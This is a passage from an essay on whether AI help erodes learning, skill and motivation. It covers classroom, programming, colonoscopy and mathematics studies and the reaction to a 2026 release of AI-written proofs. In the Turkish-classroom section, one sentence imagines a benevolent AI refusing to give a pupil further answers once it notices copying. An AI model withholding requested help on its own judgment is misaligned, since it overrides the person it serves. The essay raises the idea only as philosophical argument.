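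The statistics also have a weakness, because players who lose heart and retire stop producing moves to analyse. The records therefore come increasingly from people who still want to play.

Tournaments also make the evidence harder to interpret, because they ban computers. Programs can find better moves than the world champion, but professionals still need their own skill to win titles and prize money. Their training therefore doesn't show that people would practise if practice brought them nothing. Amateurs who play their friends for no reward are better evidence. They could get better moves from a machine but don't want them, much as theories of achievement would predict.

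### Hints and answers in Turkish classrooms

A pupil doing algebra homework differs from a chess player because a machine can do the homework for her. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when it does in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). Nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest used only textbooks and other traditional resources.

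Both assistants ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The working-paper version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that pupils with GPT Base did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better. On the next test, which pupils took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had an assistant. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as pupils who had practised on their own.

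For every ten practice problems a pupil solved alone, a pupil with the tutor solved almost 23, but apparently learned no more. Pupils with GPT Base used it as a crutch. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* adds that they sometimes copied its wrong answers, and that their performance didn't match what they thought they had learned. A more recent model would make fewer mistakes, but pupils could copy its answers just as easily.

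The experiment covered one subject in one country, and the sessions made up only about 15 per cent of the curriculum. It also tested GPT Base, a tool that does what pupils ask and wasn't designed to promote their learning or wellbeing. A benevolent AI would notice that a pupil was copying and might refuse to give her the next answer, which is a small, practical reason to doubt premise 2. But this reason applies only if the AI's power is limited, because an AI that could install algebra overnight wouldn't have to withhold answers for her to learn it.

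### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

Adults who choose to learn something might use AI more carefully than teenagers with homework. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes, and a randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

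The AI group averaged 4.15 points less on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15 per cent. The AI group didn't finish significantly sooner, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Those without AI ran into more errors, typically three instead of one. They did especially well on questions about finding faults in code, probably because they'd had to fix their own mistakes.

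Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in six ways:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Got it to find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Got code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
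| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The table suggests that asking for explanations preserves learning, but the groups are tiny, and the 86 per cent comes from two people. The programmers also chose their own methods, so the curious ones may have both asked better questions and learned more for some other reason.

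Both groups said they enjoyed the tasks. Some people in the AI group wrote that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. They wanted to understand something the machine could already do, perhaps because it interested them, because programmers with such knowledge get better jobs, or both. The researchers paid everyone a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to take their time. Newer tools can do much longer programming tasks with less human involvement, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with them.

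Results from other experiments differ on whether AI helps or harms learning on average, but several show the same difference between asking for explanations and asking for answers. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave an assistant to some of 211 participants, who then scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the others on a test without it. Most of that gain lasted at least a week, but people who had used the assistant to write text for them lost theirs. Another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, found that AI help lowered later scores, mainly among people who had asked for solutions.

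Researchers have measured motivation much less often. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, cited in the same review, 117 people wrote essays. ChatGPT improved the essays without detectably changing how much people learned or how interested they were in the task for its own sake. An experiment of that size could easily miss a small loss of interest, and it couldn't show the effects of years of such help.

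Song Yao followed people for longer, using records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 members of the competitive programming website Codeforces. These records don't show who used AI, so the study relies on indirect signs, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among members with no link to two major contests that ban AI, those who showed stronger signs after ChatGPT's release improved slightly less. Among recent entrants who reached the university contest, a larger increase in these signs was associated with higher team scores, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps people who expect to compete without AI use it to practise harder. But programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, so this evidence is only suggestive.

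### Doctors when the AI is switched off

People can also lose a skill they already have. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The centres had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that in the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it. The review points out that this wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

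A later Norwegian trial did not find that doctors lost skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after they lost it. Inexperienced doctors found more while they had AI, but afterwards they did no better than at the start, after allowing for differences between patients. The trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent.

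If the Polish doctors did lose some of their skill, that is alarming because the skill is still valuable to patients, who depend on it whenever the AI is off or misses a growth. If an AI were always available and never missed a growth, the doctors' decline wouldn't harm patients. It would then be a loss only if spotting growths were worth doing for its own sake, and few doctors would want to keep patients waiting so that they could practise it.

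### The manuscripts of October 2026

Mathematicians often say that proving theorems is worth doing for its own sake, so their reaction to machines that do it better is especially interesting. Competitions for schoolchildren raise few difficulties, even though AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The problems already have known answers, so a machine that solves them takes nothing from the contestants, who are in much the same position as chess players.

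Research is different because only one person, or one machine, can be first. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, produced by a model it hadn't released or named. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, as saying that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics.

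Mathematicians have yet to confirm much of this. OpenAI checked many of the proofs with Lean, a program that tests whether each step follows from the last. But Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but it doesn't claim in this release to have solved any of the other five still open. Premise 1 is therefore not yet true of mathematics, although it is much closer to true than it was a few years ago.

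Some mathematicians were thrilled and others appalled. The objections fall into two groups, which have different implications for the value of growth. The first is that the machine proved results before the people working on them could. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, believes the release wiped out the research programmes of many young mathematicians. Buckmaster is in a dispute with OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes problem, but the harm he describes is easy to believe, because a student who has spent four years on a conjecture can't get a doctorate for proving it if a machine has just published a proof.

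The other objection is that the machine didn't give mathematicians what they want. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. Two days after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called for a science that "centres human understanding", according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Some of the manuscripts are hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the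 bin.

A better machine could write clearer papers, and OpenAI has promised better explanations. But people would still have to study them to understand the proofs, so mathematicians would have plenty to learn, at least until someone can put that understanding directly into their minds. Learning doesn't give them back the chance to be the first to prove something, and universities award degrees and jobs largely for new results. Changing those rewards might relieve some of the present distress, but some may come from losing the chance to be first, which universities couldn't restore.

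It is too early to tell how large each part is. The people who speak to reporters in the first weeks may not be typical, and mathematicians who are angry now may still return to their work. Many Go players were sad at first and later became enthusiastic, but they could keep computers out of their tournaments. Mathematicians could also hold contests without machines, but they can't make a theorem unknown again after a machine has proved it.
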